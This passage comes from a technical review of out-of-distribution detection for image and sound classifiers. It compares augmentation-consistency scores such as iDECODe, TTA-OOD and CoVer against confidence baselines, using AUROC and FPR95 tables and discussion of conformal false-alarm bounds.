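| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.879 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| LSUN | 0.899 | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
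| Places365 | 0.835 | 0.969 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

Increasing the number of alterations from one to five raises the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, and increasing it to twenty adds at most another 0.02. Confidence still does better on LSUN and on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are the most similar to those of CIFAR-10.

The comparison with confidence has two weaknesses. First, the confidence scores come from a classifier that Kaur and colleagues trained on top of the frozen transformation-predicting network. It classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a classifier trained end to end on the classes might have been a stronger baseline. Second, the near-perfect result on Places365 is hard to interpret. LSUN also contains scenes, but the same detector reaches only 0.860 on it, so the Places365 result may depend more on how the images were resized or compressed than on their content.

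The choice of alterations also matters. In another experiment, the network only had to recognise which of four ranges a rotation angle fell into. With five rotations per image, the AUROC rose to 0.831 on CIFAR-100, level with confidence, but fell to 0.924 on house numbers and 0.882 on Places365. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose the best set of alterations in advance.

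Using five rotations instead of one added less than 0.015 on every set. Five draws from four ranges must repeat at least one range, so the extra copies probably carry little new information.

### Single classes and sound recordings

The paper also includes the test that Golan and El-Yaniv used, with one CIFAR-10 class as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. Confidence can't serve as a baseline, because a classifier with only one class always gives it a probability of 1. iDECODe's average AUROC was 0.908 with one rotation and 0.912 with five. The best competitor, which predicts rotations and shifts separately, reached 0.901.

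On CIFAR-100, with each of the 20 broad groups of classes treated as familiar in turn, iDECODe reached 0.807. CSI, which trains a network to tell familiar images from heavily altered versions of them, reached 0.896. Kaur and colleagues point out that iDECODe needs no unfamiliar data during training, but CSI makes its "unfamiliar" examples from familiar images.

The sound experiments come closest to testing whether unstable answers reveal unfamiliar inputs, because they compare an ordinary classifier's outputs across altered copies of the same recording. The researchers sorted twenty kinds of sound into four sets of five, one of which contains glass, hi-hat, piano, rain and slamming. They trained a classifier on each set, using recordings with short stretches of time or bands of frequency masked out, and then tested it with the other three sets as unfamiliar sounds.

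| Score (AUROC) | Average over the four sets |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.553 |
| One masked copy | 0.566 |
| Five masked copies | 0.593 |
| Twenty masked copies | 0.601 |

With twenty copies, consistency beat confidence on all four sets, by 0.02 to 0.07. With one copy, it lost to confidence on two of them. Even the best average was only 0.10 above guessing, so instability gave some information about whether an input was unfamiliar, but not enough for a usable detector.

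### What the bound covers

The bound limits how often the detector flags familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Kaur and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with calibration sets of 1,000 images and ten thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50. The average false-alarm rate stayed at or below the threshold.

The false-alarm bound doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses. At a threshold that accepts 90% of CIFAR-10 images, iDECODe with twenty alterations missed 49% of CIFAR-100 images, the same share as confidence. A score drawn at random would also satisfy the bound, and it would flag 5% of familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) point out in *Beyond Validity* that even a rule that never flags anything meets every target for false alarms.

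Calibrating plain confidence in the same way would give the same bound on false alarms, so the bound is not evidence that instability indicates unfamiliarity. Calibration converts a score into a rank and leaves the order of the images almost unchanged, which is why the AUROC for one alteration was practically the same with and without calibration.

Exchangeability fails if the new images were taken under different conditions from the calibration images. If an engineer calibrates on daytime photographs and then runs the detector at night, the false-alarm rate can rise well above 5%. In the benchmark of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, a blurry photo of a dog is in-distribution, but the false-alarm bound doesn't apply to it unless the calibration set contains similarly blurry photos.

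Even with exchangeable data, the bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that an "unlucky" set can give a detector that raises too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) measured false-alarm rates with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each. The rates varied around the target as the Beta distribution predicts.

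By the same formula, if many engineers each calibrated on their own 99 images and flagged p-values up to 0.05, about 44% of them would have a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about one in forty would have one above 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, the false-alarm rate would typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set, though using it sometimes means detecting fewer unfamiliar inputs.

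Most alarms can be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare, so statisticians may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values of a batch and flagging the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k$ times the target rate divided by the batch size.

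This makes the size of the calibration set even more important. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 new ones and a target of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, so the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains only five unfamiliar inputs, the procedure will find about 3% of them on average, even if the score separates them perfectly from the familiar ones.

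## Unfamiliar photographs and endoscopy images that shift more under augmentation

iDECODe needs a specially trained network for photographs, so a detector that works with an ordinary classifier would be more convenient. He, Teng and Yuan (2022) proposed one, TTA-AD, in *Anomaly Detection with Test Time Augmentation and Consistency Evaluation*, after observing that a trained network's predictions for an image and its altered versions are more consistent when the image is in-distribution.

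The TTA-AD experiments used high-resolution photographs, with one whole dataset treated as familiar and another as unfamiliar. TTA-AD matched or beat existing classifier-based methods and cut their running time by 60 to 90%. Matching those methods is weaker evidence than it sounds, because confidence itself did best overall in the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues. As with iDECODe's result on Places365, differences in resolution or compression between the datasets could also explain some of the result.

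### The runner-up classes

According to He and colleagues, the key to TTA-AD is the "remaining classes", those other than the predicted one. Suppose the toy network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for fox and 0.04 for dog, and gives a blurred copy 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The label and confidence are the same, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.075, all of it from fox and dog. A plausible explanation is that a cat's runners-up are usually animals that resemble cats, with or without blur, while the runners-up for a street sign may depend on incidental details that the blur removes.

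*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports the idea that the remaining classes carry information. Unfamiliar images tend to have a lower top logit and higher other logits. The paper's score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the top logit and the rest. Logits of 3.1, 0.4 and 0 give a gap of 2.9, while the flatter set 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0 gives 0.9. But LogitGap uses only the original image, so its success doesn't show that changes in the remaining classes under augmentation are informative.

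The ablations in *TriScore*, which compares each image with a flipped and a cropped copy, come closer to testing that. The table gives averages over four networks trained on ImageNet. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar, as in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues.

| Score from the same three views | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label change? | 0.633 | 100% |
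| How much does the entropy vary? | 0.724 | 72% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence over all classes | 0.787 | 54% |

The label score performs badly because, with two augmented copies, it can only count zero, one or two label changes. More than 5% of the unfamiliar images must have kept their label on both copies, so catching 95% of them means flagging every image. The divergence does much better because it uses all the class probabilities, as He and colleagues would predict, although it also includes the predicted class's probability.

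Confidence on the original image averages an AUROC of 0.823 and an FPR95 of 58% on the same four networks, so the divergence ranks images less well overall but has a slightly lower FPR95. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tables, and two of the paper's ablations give AUROCs almost 0.08 apart for another of its scores. Within a single ablation, adding the divergence to the detector's other two signals raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.829 and lowered FPR95 from 59% to 54%, which suggests that it contributes a little that the other signals don't.

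### Cropping and sharpening

The divergence in *TriScore* always combines the flip and the crop, so the results above don't show what cropping contributes. The paper separates them only for attacked images, where adding the crop to the flip raised the full detector's AUROC by 0.008 on one network and 0.001 on another, and lowered it by 0.008 and 0.022 on the other two. Varying the crop to keep 80%, 90% or 95% of the picture changed the AUROC by about 0.015 on one network and by practically nothing on the other three. On ordinary unfamiliar images, no single setting of this kind changed the AUROC by more than 0.031.

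*CSI* (2020), the specially trained detector that beat iDECODe on CIFAR-100, also uses crops, but it averages its novelty score over randomly altered copies instead of comparing them. With one CIFAR-10 class as familiar, going from 4 copies to 40 raised the AUROC from 0.922 to 0.941. During training, the crops covered anything from 8% to 100% of the image, and the very small ones added noise to the score. Using only crops of 54%, the middle of that range, raised the AUROC slightly further, to 0.943.

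There is even less evidence on sharpening. Golan and El-Yaniv got a poor result with it, but their method recognises which alteration was applied to an image and does not compare predictions. *TriScore* tests flips, crops and a change of brightness but not sharpening, and Kalita and Singh's six operations include neither sharpening nor cropping. An engineer who wants to use sharpened copies would have to test them from scratch.

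### Changes chosen to lower confidence

Flips and crops are arbitrary choices, and a given image may happen to be insensitive to them. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead look for the small change that lowers the network's confidence the most. Their method, PRO, repeatedly shifts every pixel a tiny step in the direction that would reduce confidence. The score is the lowest confidence found across the original image and its altered versions.

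They expect familiar images to lose less confidence, and for adversarially trained networks they can prove part of this. The training loss for an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right label after the most harmful small change. If the average loss stays below $\mathcal{E}$, then

$$\text{average worst-case confidence} > e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

For example, if two images have worst-case probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average loss is 0.40. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.67 on their average worst-case probability, which is actually 0.70. This bound covers only familiar images. Training neither keeps confidence high on unfamiliar images nor forces it to fall.

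In the experiments, confidence fell further for unfamiliar images on an adversarially trained network. PRO also helped with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, FPR95 fell from 53% to 38%, while AUROC rose only from 0.872 to 0.882. Averaged over six unfamiliar sets, FPR95 fell from 37% to 31% and AUROC barely rose, from 0.898 to 0.901. On handwritten digits, both measures got worse.

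Liang and colleagues had earlier nudged images in the opposite direction, to raise the network's confidence. When Chen and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-100, it reached an AUROC of 0.822, lower than plain confidence without the nudge. Their explanation is that the network was already confident about familiar images, so the nudge mainly made it falsely confident about unfamiliar images that resembled them.

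PRO is good evidence that unfamiliar images are more fragile, but this fragility is to changes fitted to each image, and the benefit appears mostly at one threshold. An ordinary blur or crop is unlikely to reveal the same fragility.

### A network that knows only healthy landmarks

Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *TTA-OOD*, applied the idea to endoscopy, in which a camera photographs the inside of the gut. There are few training images of rare diseases, so the researchers trained classifiers only on images of healthy tissue and treated every abnormal finding as out-of-distribution.

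The images came from KvasirV2, a public dataset with eight categories. Three are landmarks of a healthy gut: the Z-line, where the oesophagus meets the stomach; the pylorus, the stomach's outlet; and the cecum, the start of the large intestine. The other five are inflammation of the oesophagus, polyps, ulcerative colitis, polyps dyed and lifted for removal, and the dyed edges left after removal. The researchers trained two networks on 2,400 healthy images and tested them on 600 healthy and 5,000 abnormal ones. ResNet-18 identified the landmarks with 98.6% accuracy and ViT-small with 99.1%.

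The single operations were a horizontal flip, a vertical flip and colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours. The composite operations applied two or three of these in sequence. The network then processed the altered image, and an existing novelty score turned its output into a number. TTA-OOD scores one altered image in place of the original. Unlike every consistency score described so far, it does not compare the altered image with the original or average over several copies.

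The study covers six scores, including plain confidence and ViM. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the image's internal representation lies outside the directions that familiar images usually occupy. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by FPR95, which here is the share of abnormal images that pass as healthy.

| Operation | ResNet-18, confidence | ResNet-18, ViM | ViT-small, confidence | ViT-small, ViM |
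|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.876 / 33.1% | 0.897 / 29.9% | 0.859 / 39.7% | 0.937 / 26.3% |
| Horizontal flip | 0.880 / 34.8% | 0.898 / 27.7% | 0.852 / 43.3% | 0.936 / 28.3% |
| Vertical flip | 0.877 / 34.4% | 0.895 / 26.4% | 0.870 / 36.5% | 0.935 / 22.1% |
| Colour jitter | 0.877 / 34.1% | 0.898 / 28.5% | 0.860 / 39.3% | 0.937 / 25.5% |
| Both flips | 0.880 / 34.9% | 0.904 / 26.7% | 0.864 / 36.6% | 0.928 / 20.9% |
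| Horizontal flip, jitter | 0.880 / 33.3% | 0.896 / 28.7% | 0.852 / 43.2% | 0.936 / 29.0% |
| Vertical flip, jitter | 0.876 / 32.5% | 0.894 / 27.9% | 0.871 / 36.2% | 0.939 / 21.0% |
| All three | 0.877 / 35.3% | 0.902 / 27.0% | 0.864 / 36.3% | 0.929 / 20.3% |

Augmentation did not consistently improve all the scores in Pokhrel and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it did. On ViT-small, the horizontal flip made all six scores worse on both measures. On ResNet-18, six of the seven operations raised the FPR95 of plain confidence. The largest improvement in the table, a drop in FPR95 from 26.3% to 20.3% for ViM on ViT-small, came with a lower AUROC.

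Many of the differences are small enough to be noise. With 600 healthy and 5,000 abnormal images, an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of roughly 0.005 to 0.01. Using the same images before and after makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that. FPR95 is less stable because its threshold depends on the 30 or so healthy images that the detector scores as most abnormal.

The choice of operations also relied on outlier data. The researchers chose the networks by their accuracy on healthy landmarks, but compared the operations on the same 5,000 abnormal images used for the final results. A hospital would have to pick an operation in advance, and the best one differed between networks and scores, so the best row of the table overstates the performance it could expect. *TriScore* avoids this problem by fixing its operations beforehand and calibrating only on familiar images.

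### How far the abnormal images moved

The proposed explanation is that altering an abnormal image moves it further in feature space, the network's internal representation, than altering a healthy one does. The researchers expected composite operations to cause a larger drift and so separate the groups better. As evidence, they report that flipping abnormal images both ways raised their average ViM score, where higher means more unfamiliar, from 6.70 to 9.41. The average for a score based on the highest logit rose only from 5.98 to 6.03.

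They report these averages for abnormal images only. If the healthy images' scores had also risen by 2.71, the ranking would be unchanged and the drift would not help detection. With both flips, ViM's AUROC rose by 0.007 on ResNet-18 and fell by 0.009 on ViT-small, so either the healthy images drifted too or the abnormal images that moved most were already easy to detect. Healthy images may well drift, since familiar medical images can be sensitive to augmentation. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) measured accuracy losses of up to 31.6 percentage points from averaging over altered copies.

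A larger change to the image does not always help either. Inverting the colours, which alters an endoscopy image drastically, cut the AUROC of the highest-logit score from 0.860 to 0.823 and raised its FPR95 from 43% to 59%. Spreading the brightness levels over the full range (equalisation) slightly raised the AUROC for both scores in that test but also raised FPR95.

A more direct test would measure how far each image's representation moves from the original to the augmented copy and compare the distances for healthy and abnormal images. TTA-OOD can't do this because it discards the original.

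### Abnormal tissue and new objects

A photograph of a street sign has no correct label in a list of animals, but an image of a polyp in the cecum can still be correctly labelled "cecum" if the label describes where the camera is. In the terms of Yang, Zhou and colleagues, an abnormal finding can therefore resemble covariate shift (a familiar class under new conditions) as much as it resembles a new class. KvasirV2 gives each image a single label, so a polyp counts as a new class wherever it is.

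Two of the five abnormal categories also show dye from a medical procedure. A detector could flag these images for their unusual colour alone, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that it can find an undyed polyp.

The opposite problem is healthy tissue that the network has no class for. The stomach wall and most of the intestine are not Z-line, pylorus or cecum, so a good novelty detector should flag even healthy pictures of them. The test set contains no such pictures, so the unfamiliar images in this experiment are the same as the abnormal ones. An ordinary examination would also produce unfamiliar images of healthy tissue, because the camera passes long stretches of healthy gut between the landmarks.

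## Averaging confidence over corrupted copies: CoVer

Unlike TTA-OOD, CoVer (short for Confidence aVerage) keeps the original image and averages the network's confidence on it with its confidence on several altered copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?*, tested it mainly with ImageNet as the familiar set. The alterations are harsher than flips and crops, and come from a standard collection of 18 corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur, spattered liquid and elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Each corruption has five levels of severity, giving 90 possible copies of every image.

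### The score

CoVer works in four steps:

1. Make $N$ corrupted copies of the image, $c_1(x)$ to $c_N(x)$.
2. Run the network on the original and on each copy, and record the highest class probability each time.
3. Average these $N+1$ numbers.
4. Accept the image as familiar if the average reaches a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N+1}\left(\max_k p_k(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k p_k(c_i(x))\right)$$

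CoVer takes the highest probability before averaging, regardless of class, so the fox and dog answers for image B in the first section would both count as support. Averaging also hides drops in confidence, so an image that scores 0.70 on both the original and one copy gets the same CoVer score as an image that drops from 0.95 to 0.45.

Most of the experiments use CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP converts an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It classifies a photograph by picking the class name that matches it most closely, without any training on ImageNet. The baseline, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), adapts the confidence baseline to CLIP by applying softmax to these similarities and taking the highest probability.

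Similarities lie between −1 and 1, and the experiments don't rescale them, so with 1,000 classes none of these confidences can exceed about 0.7%. Only the ranking of images matters, and in this range, ranking by confidence is nearly the same as ranking by the gap between the best match and the average match.

### A bad copy that improves the average

Confidence on a corrupted copy can be worse at detecting unfamiliar images than confidence on the original, yet including it in the average can still improve detection. In this invented example, three images are familiar and three are unfamiliar.

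| Image | Original | Corrupted copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 |
| Familiar, fairly clear | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Familiar, hesitant | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Unfamiliar, overconfident | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar, middling | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Unfamiliar, low | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 |

On the originals, the familiar image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. In the ninth, the hesitant familiar image scores below the overconfident unfamiliar one. On the corrupted copies, the two clearer familiar images both score below the middling unfamiliar one, and the AUROC falls to 0.78. The two sets of scores misrank different pairs, and averaging them puts every familiar image above every unfamiliar one.

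Something similar happens in the real data. With CLIP-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, the original images alone give an average AUROC of 0.908. Copies with the most severe contrast change give 0.742, but averaging the confidence over the originals and these copies gives 0.918.

### Confidence mutation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call confidence mutation. They compare unfamiliar images that the network is overconfident about with familiar images that it is hesitant about. The network's confidence on the original images is similar for both groups, so a threshold cannot reliably separate them. Under the same corruption, confidence drops more on average for the unfamiliar images. In the table above, it drops by 0.50 for the overconfident unfamiliar image and by 0.05 for the hesitant familiar one.

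This pattern would appear even if corruption affected both kinds of image equally. An unfamiliar image with unusually high confidence probably got that score partly by chance, so its confidence will tend to fall towards the low average of its group when the network scores a second version of it. For the same reason, a familiar image with unusually low confidence will tend to rise towards the higher average of its own group. Confidence mutation therefore doesn't prove that unfamiliar images are more fragile. Averaging may help simply because two noisy measurements are more reliable than one.

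The paper's appendix similarly shows that, across all images, corruption lowers average confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, because familiar images start with higher confidence and have further to fall. A detector that flagged images for losing confidence would therefore probably flag too many familiar ones. CoVer avoids this by using the average confidence instead of the drop.

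The gap between the two groups' averages narrows, so the improvement must come from a smaller spread within the groups. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, with means $\mu_{in}$ and $\mu_{out}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{in}$ and $\sigma_{out}$, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images lies 1.645 standard deviations below their mean. The share of unfamiliar images above it is

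$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_{in} - (\mu_{in} - \mu_{out})}{\sigma_{out}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose the means are 4 units apart and both standard deviations are 2, which gives an FPR95 of 36%. If averaging shrinks the gap to 3.5 and the familiar spread to 1.5, FPR95 falls to 30%. If the gap shrinks but the spread stays at 2, it rises to 46%.

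The appendix also gives a proof that CoVer must lower FPR95, but the proof counts the narrower gap as an advantage because its formula puts the threshold above 95% of the familiar images instead of below them. With the correct threshold, the two changes have opposite effects on FPR95, and only experiments can show which is larger.

The detector PRO relies on a similar premise and searches for the small change that lowers confidence most. Chen and colleagues found that PRO helped less as the number of classes grew. On an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, it raised the AUROC for near classes from 0.803 to 0.808 but slightly worsened FPR95, from 54.8% to 56.1%. They attributed the smaller benefit to the familiar images, whose confidence shifted more under the same perturbation when there were more classes. Most of the CoVer experiments use 1,000 classes, so any difference between how much confidence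 shifts for familiar and unfamiliar images is likely to be small there.

### Fine detail as an explanation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also propose a reason why corruption should lower confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. An image's low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and its high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. They suggest that a familiar image has meaningful low-frequency content that survives corruption, whereas overconfidence on an unfamiliar image comes from meaningless high-frequency detail that corruption destroys.

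The paper's direct evidence is a set of example images, split into low and high frequencies and shown with maps of the regions that influenced the network. After corruption, the network still attends to the object in familiar images that it classifies with low confidence, but the influential regions disappear in unfamiliar images that it is overconfident about. These examples illustrate the explanation but can't establish how often it holds.

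The effects of different corruptions also count against the account that corruption works by destroying fine detail. CoVer's main illustrations use a change of contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that contrast and fog act mostly on low frequencies, while blur and added noise act more on high ones. If the account were right, blur and perhaps noise should help CoVer most. Blur does help, but fog and contrast help about as much, and Gaussian noise hardly changes the AUROC. Noise may fail to help because it adds fine detail instead of removing it, but that doesn't explain why fog helps.

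Networks also rely on fine detail to recognise familiar images. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on images containing only high frequencies, which were nearly invisible to people, and still got about 50% accuracy. Classifiers trained on images reduced to blobs of colour got a little over 30%.

The best support comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026) split images into frequency bands, fed each band separately to networks trained on CIFAR-100, and measured how far apart familiar and unfamiliar images were in feature space. The middle and high bands separated the two groups more clearly than the low bands did, across several ways of training the network. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave the network extra high-frequency information instead of blurring it away. They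 say that their measurement doesn't establish a causal mechanism. The result suggests that fine detail distinguishes the two groups, but not that it makes networks overconfident about unfamiliar images.

### Results on ImageNet

With CLIP-B/16, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared CoVer with MCM on four unfamiliar sets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

| Unfamiliar images | MCM, AUROC / FPR95 | CoVer, AUROC / FPR95 |
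|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.946 / 31.0% | 0.960 / 22.6% |
| SUN | 0.926 / 37.6% | 0.934 / 32.9% |
| Places | 0.898 / 44.7% | 0.903 / 40.7% |
| Textures | 0.861 / 57.8% | 0.901 / 43.4% |
| Average | 0.908 / 42.7% | 0.925 / 34.9% |

CoVer improves every row, but about 60% of the gain in average AUROC comes from Textures. The paper also reports a lower average for CoVer on the same network, with an AUROC of 0.921 and an FPR95 of 36.6%. The published recipe corresponds to this lower result. It applies six corruptions (brightness, saturation, fog and three kinds of blur) at severities 1 and 2, which makes twelve copies plus the original, so each image takes thirteen runs of the network. CoVer also beat MCM on six other CLIP-style networks, by between 0.004 and 0.018 in AUROC.

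CoVer can average scores other than confidence. The next table shows results for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with several scores computed after modifying its activations or weights. ASH, for example, removes most of the activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest. ASH-B and ASH-S are two versions of it.

| Base score, ResNet-50 | Original only, AUROC / FPR95 | With CoVer, AUROC / FPR95 |
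|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.820 / 67.0% | 0.840 / 61.4% |
| DICE | 0.908 / 34.8% | 0.929 / 29.2% |
| ASH-B | 0.909 / 39.0% | 0.936 / 26.5% |
| ReAct | 0.930 / 31.4% | 0.945 / 25.5% |
| ASH-S | 0.951 / 22.7% | 0.954 / 21.8% |

CoVer adds almost nothing to ASH-S, the strongest score, and on Textures it made both measures slightly worse. ASH-S alone needs only one run of the network and beats all the other scores, even when those are combined with CoVer. An engineer with an ordinary classifier would gain far more by replacing confidence with ASH-S than by averaging confidence over corrupted copies.

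The 0.020 gain for plain confidence is still evidence that corrupted copies carry information about novelty. Kalita and Singh saw a similar gain in error detection on CIFAR-10. Averaging confidence over copies raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939, while agreement-based scores did worse than plain confidence.

### Similar classes

The four test sets are fairly easy to tell from ImageNet. A harder test uses subsets of ImageNet as both the familiar and the unfamiliar group. ImageNet-10 has ten classes like those of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-20 has twenty classes similar to those in ImageNet-10, so a detector may have to tell familiar dogs from unfamiliar wolves.

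| Familiar | Unfamiliar | MCM, AUROC / FPR95 | CoVer, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 0.9860 / 6.0% | 0.9868 / 4.1% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 0.9769 / 17.1% | 0.9760 / 14.6% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 0.9930 / 2.3% | 0.9928 / 1.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 0.8650 / 66.2% | 0.8638 / 65.6% |

CoVer has a slightly lower AUROC than MCM in three of the four pairings, but a lower FPR95 in all four. The AUROC differences are at most 0.0012, so CoVer ranks similar classes about as well as MCM does. It improves on MCM only around the threshold, and by less than one percentage point in the hardest pairing.

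A test with ResNet-50 gave a similar result. On NINCO, a set of unfamiliar photographs that its makers checked for hidden ImageNet classes, adding CoVer to ASH raised AUROC from 0.823 to 0.828 and lowered FPR95 from 69.2% to 68.6%. Corrupted copies seem to help mostly when the unfamiliar images are very different from the familiar ones, as with iDECODe.

### Type, strength and number of corruptions

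The CoVer paper tests all 18 corruptions at all five severities, each time averaging the confidence on one corrupted copy with the confidence on the original. The table shows the AUROC for seven of the corruptions. MCM on the original alone scores 0.908.

| Corruption | Average, severity 1 | Average, severity 3 | Average, severity 5 | Copy alone, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.742 |
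| Fog | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.841 |
| Brightness | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.892 |
| Defocus blur | 0.917 | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.614 |
| Spatter | 0.910 | 0.905 | 0.894 | 0.769 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.871 | 0.581 |

At severity 5, averaging gives a higher AUROC than the original input alone for only five of the 18 corruptions, and a lower one for the other thirteen. The large improvement the paper presents is over the corrupted copy alone, which averaging beats for all 18, but the user already has the original.

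Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that spatter and elastic distortion fail because they damage the meaningful content of the picture too much. Both help slightly at severity 1, so the failure depends on strength as well as type. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) suggests that elastic distortion is so harmful because it changes low and high frequencies together. In that paper, it lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers more than fog or Gaussian blur did.

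The steep falls for single corrupted copies in the last column of the table may also depend on the score, not just the network. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) corrupted both familiar and unfamiliar images and ran them through CLIP-B/16 with a different score. For most corruptions, the AUROC stayed stable or declined gradually, even at high severity.

Adding copies helps only up to a point, and sometimes not at all. With severity-1 copies, the score rises steadily from 0.911 with one copy to 0.916 with six when the sequence starts with contrast. When it starts with defocus blur, the score is 0.917 with one copy and 0.918 with six, with small ups and downs between. The paper suggests that extra corruptions can start to disturb familiar images more than they expose unfamiliar ones.

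Which corrupted copy is used can matter more than how many. One copy with contrast corruption at severity 4 gives an AUROC of 0.923 and an FPR95 of 35.3%, better than the published recipe of twelve copies. Nobody could have picked that copy without seeing the test results, but the comparison shows that more computation does not always improve detection.

CoVer's results don't carry over to every kind of altered copy. CoVer uses no crops, and *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) warns that augmentation can make CLIP overconfident. A crop that covers 8% of a picture and shows only background may get a confident label, which could raise the average confidence of an unfamiliar image. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025), which also detects unfamiliar images without training on the familiar classes, selects the views with the highest confidence instead of averaging all of them. Selection improved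 its results even when the views didn't have to share a label.

### Choosing corruptions with house numbers

CoVer has no rule for picking corruptions in advance, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They chose corruptions separately for each base score by testing on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the unfamiliar data. With ResNet-50 and plain confidence, the original image alone gave an AUROC of 0.975. Brightness, fog and motion blur raised it to between 0.986 and 0.988, so the researchers kept them. They rejected snow, impulse noise and spatter, which lowered it to 0.894, 0.947 and 0.959 respectively.

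This is better practice than in the endoscopy study, because SVHN is not one of the four test sets. But the method still needs unfamiliar images, and house numbers are a poor stand-in for near classes. A corruption that helps separate house numbers from ImageNet photographs may not help separate wolves from dogs.

The paper also includes a check that limits this problem, using one mild brightness copy for every base score.

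| Base score | Original only, AUROC / FPR95 | With one brightness copy, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, ResNet-50 | 0.930 / 31.4% | 0.939 / 28.1% |
| DICE, ResNet-50 | 0.908 / 34.8% | 0.920 / 31.7% |
| ASH-B, ResNet-50 | 0.909 / 39.0% | 0.922 / 30.6% |
| MCM, CLIP-B/16 | 0.908 / 42.7% | 0.911 / 41.5% |

The copy helps in every case and gives ASH-B about half of its full gain. CLIP gains only 0.003 from it, compared with a headline improvement of 0.017, so most of CLIP's improvement depends on choosing the right corruptions.

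## Whether consistency adds anything to ordinary confidence: a 2026 test

CoVer raised the AUROC of plain confidence by about 0.02, using up to thirteen runs of the network per image. This result does not show whether the altered copies carry information that the network's output on the original lacks, or whether the extra runs only give a steadier estimate of the same confidence. In a study released in October 2026, Kalita and Singh examined when consistency scores add something to the original output, mainly for detecting errors but also for detecting unfamiliar and attacked images.

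### Six operations and one combined score

Kalita and Singh altered every image with their six mild operations: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. From the original and the six copies they computed two numbers. Label stability (LS) is their name for agreement. Confidence deviation (CD) is the average amount by which the highest probability rises or falls between the original and a copy. The combined score (CS) gives the two equal weight:

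$$\text{CS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{LS} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{CD})$$

If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is ½ × 0.83 + ½ × 0.94, or about 0.89. Choosing the weights on separate images, instead of setting both to ½, gave the same test AUROC to three decimal places.

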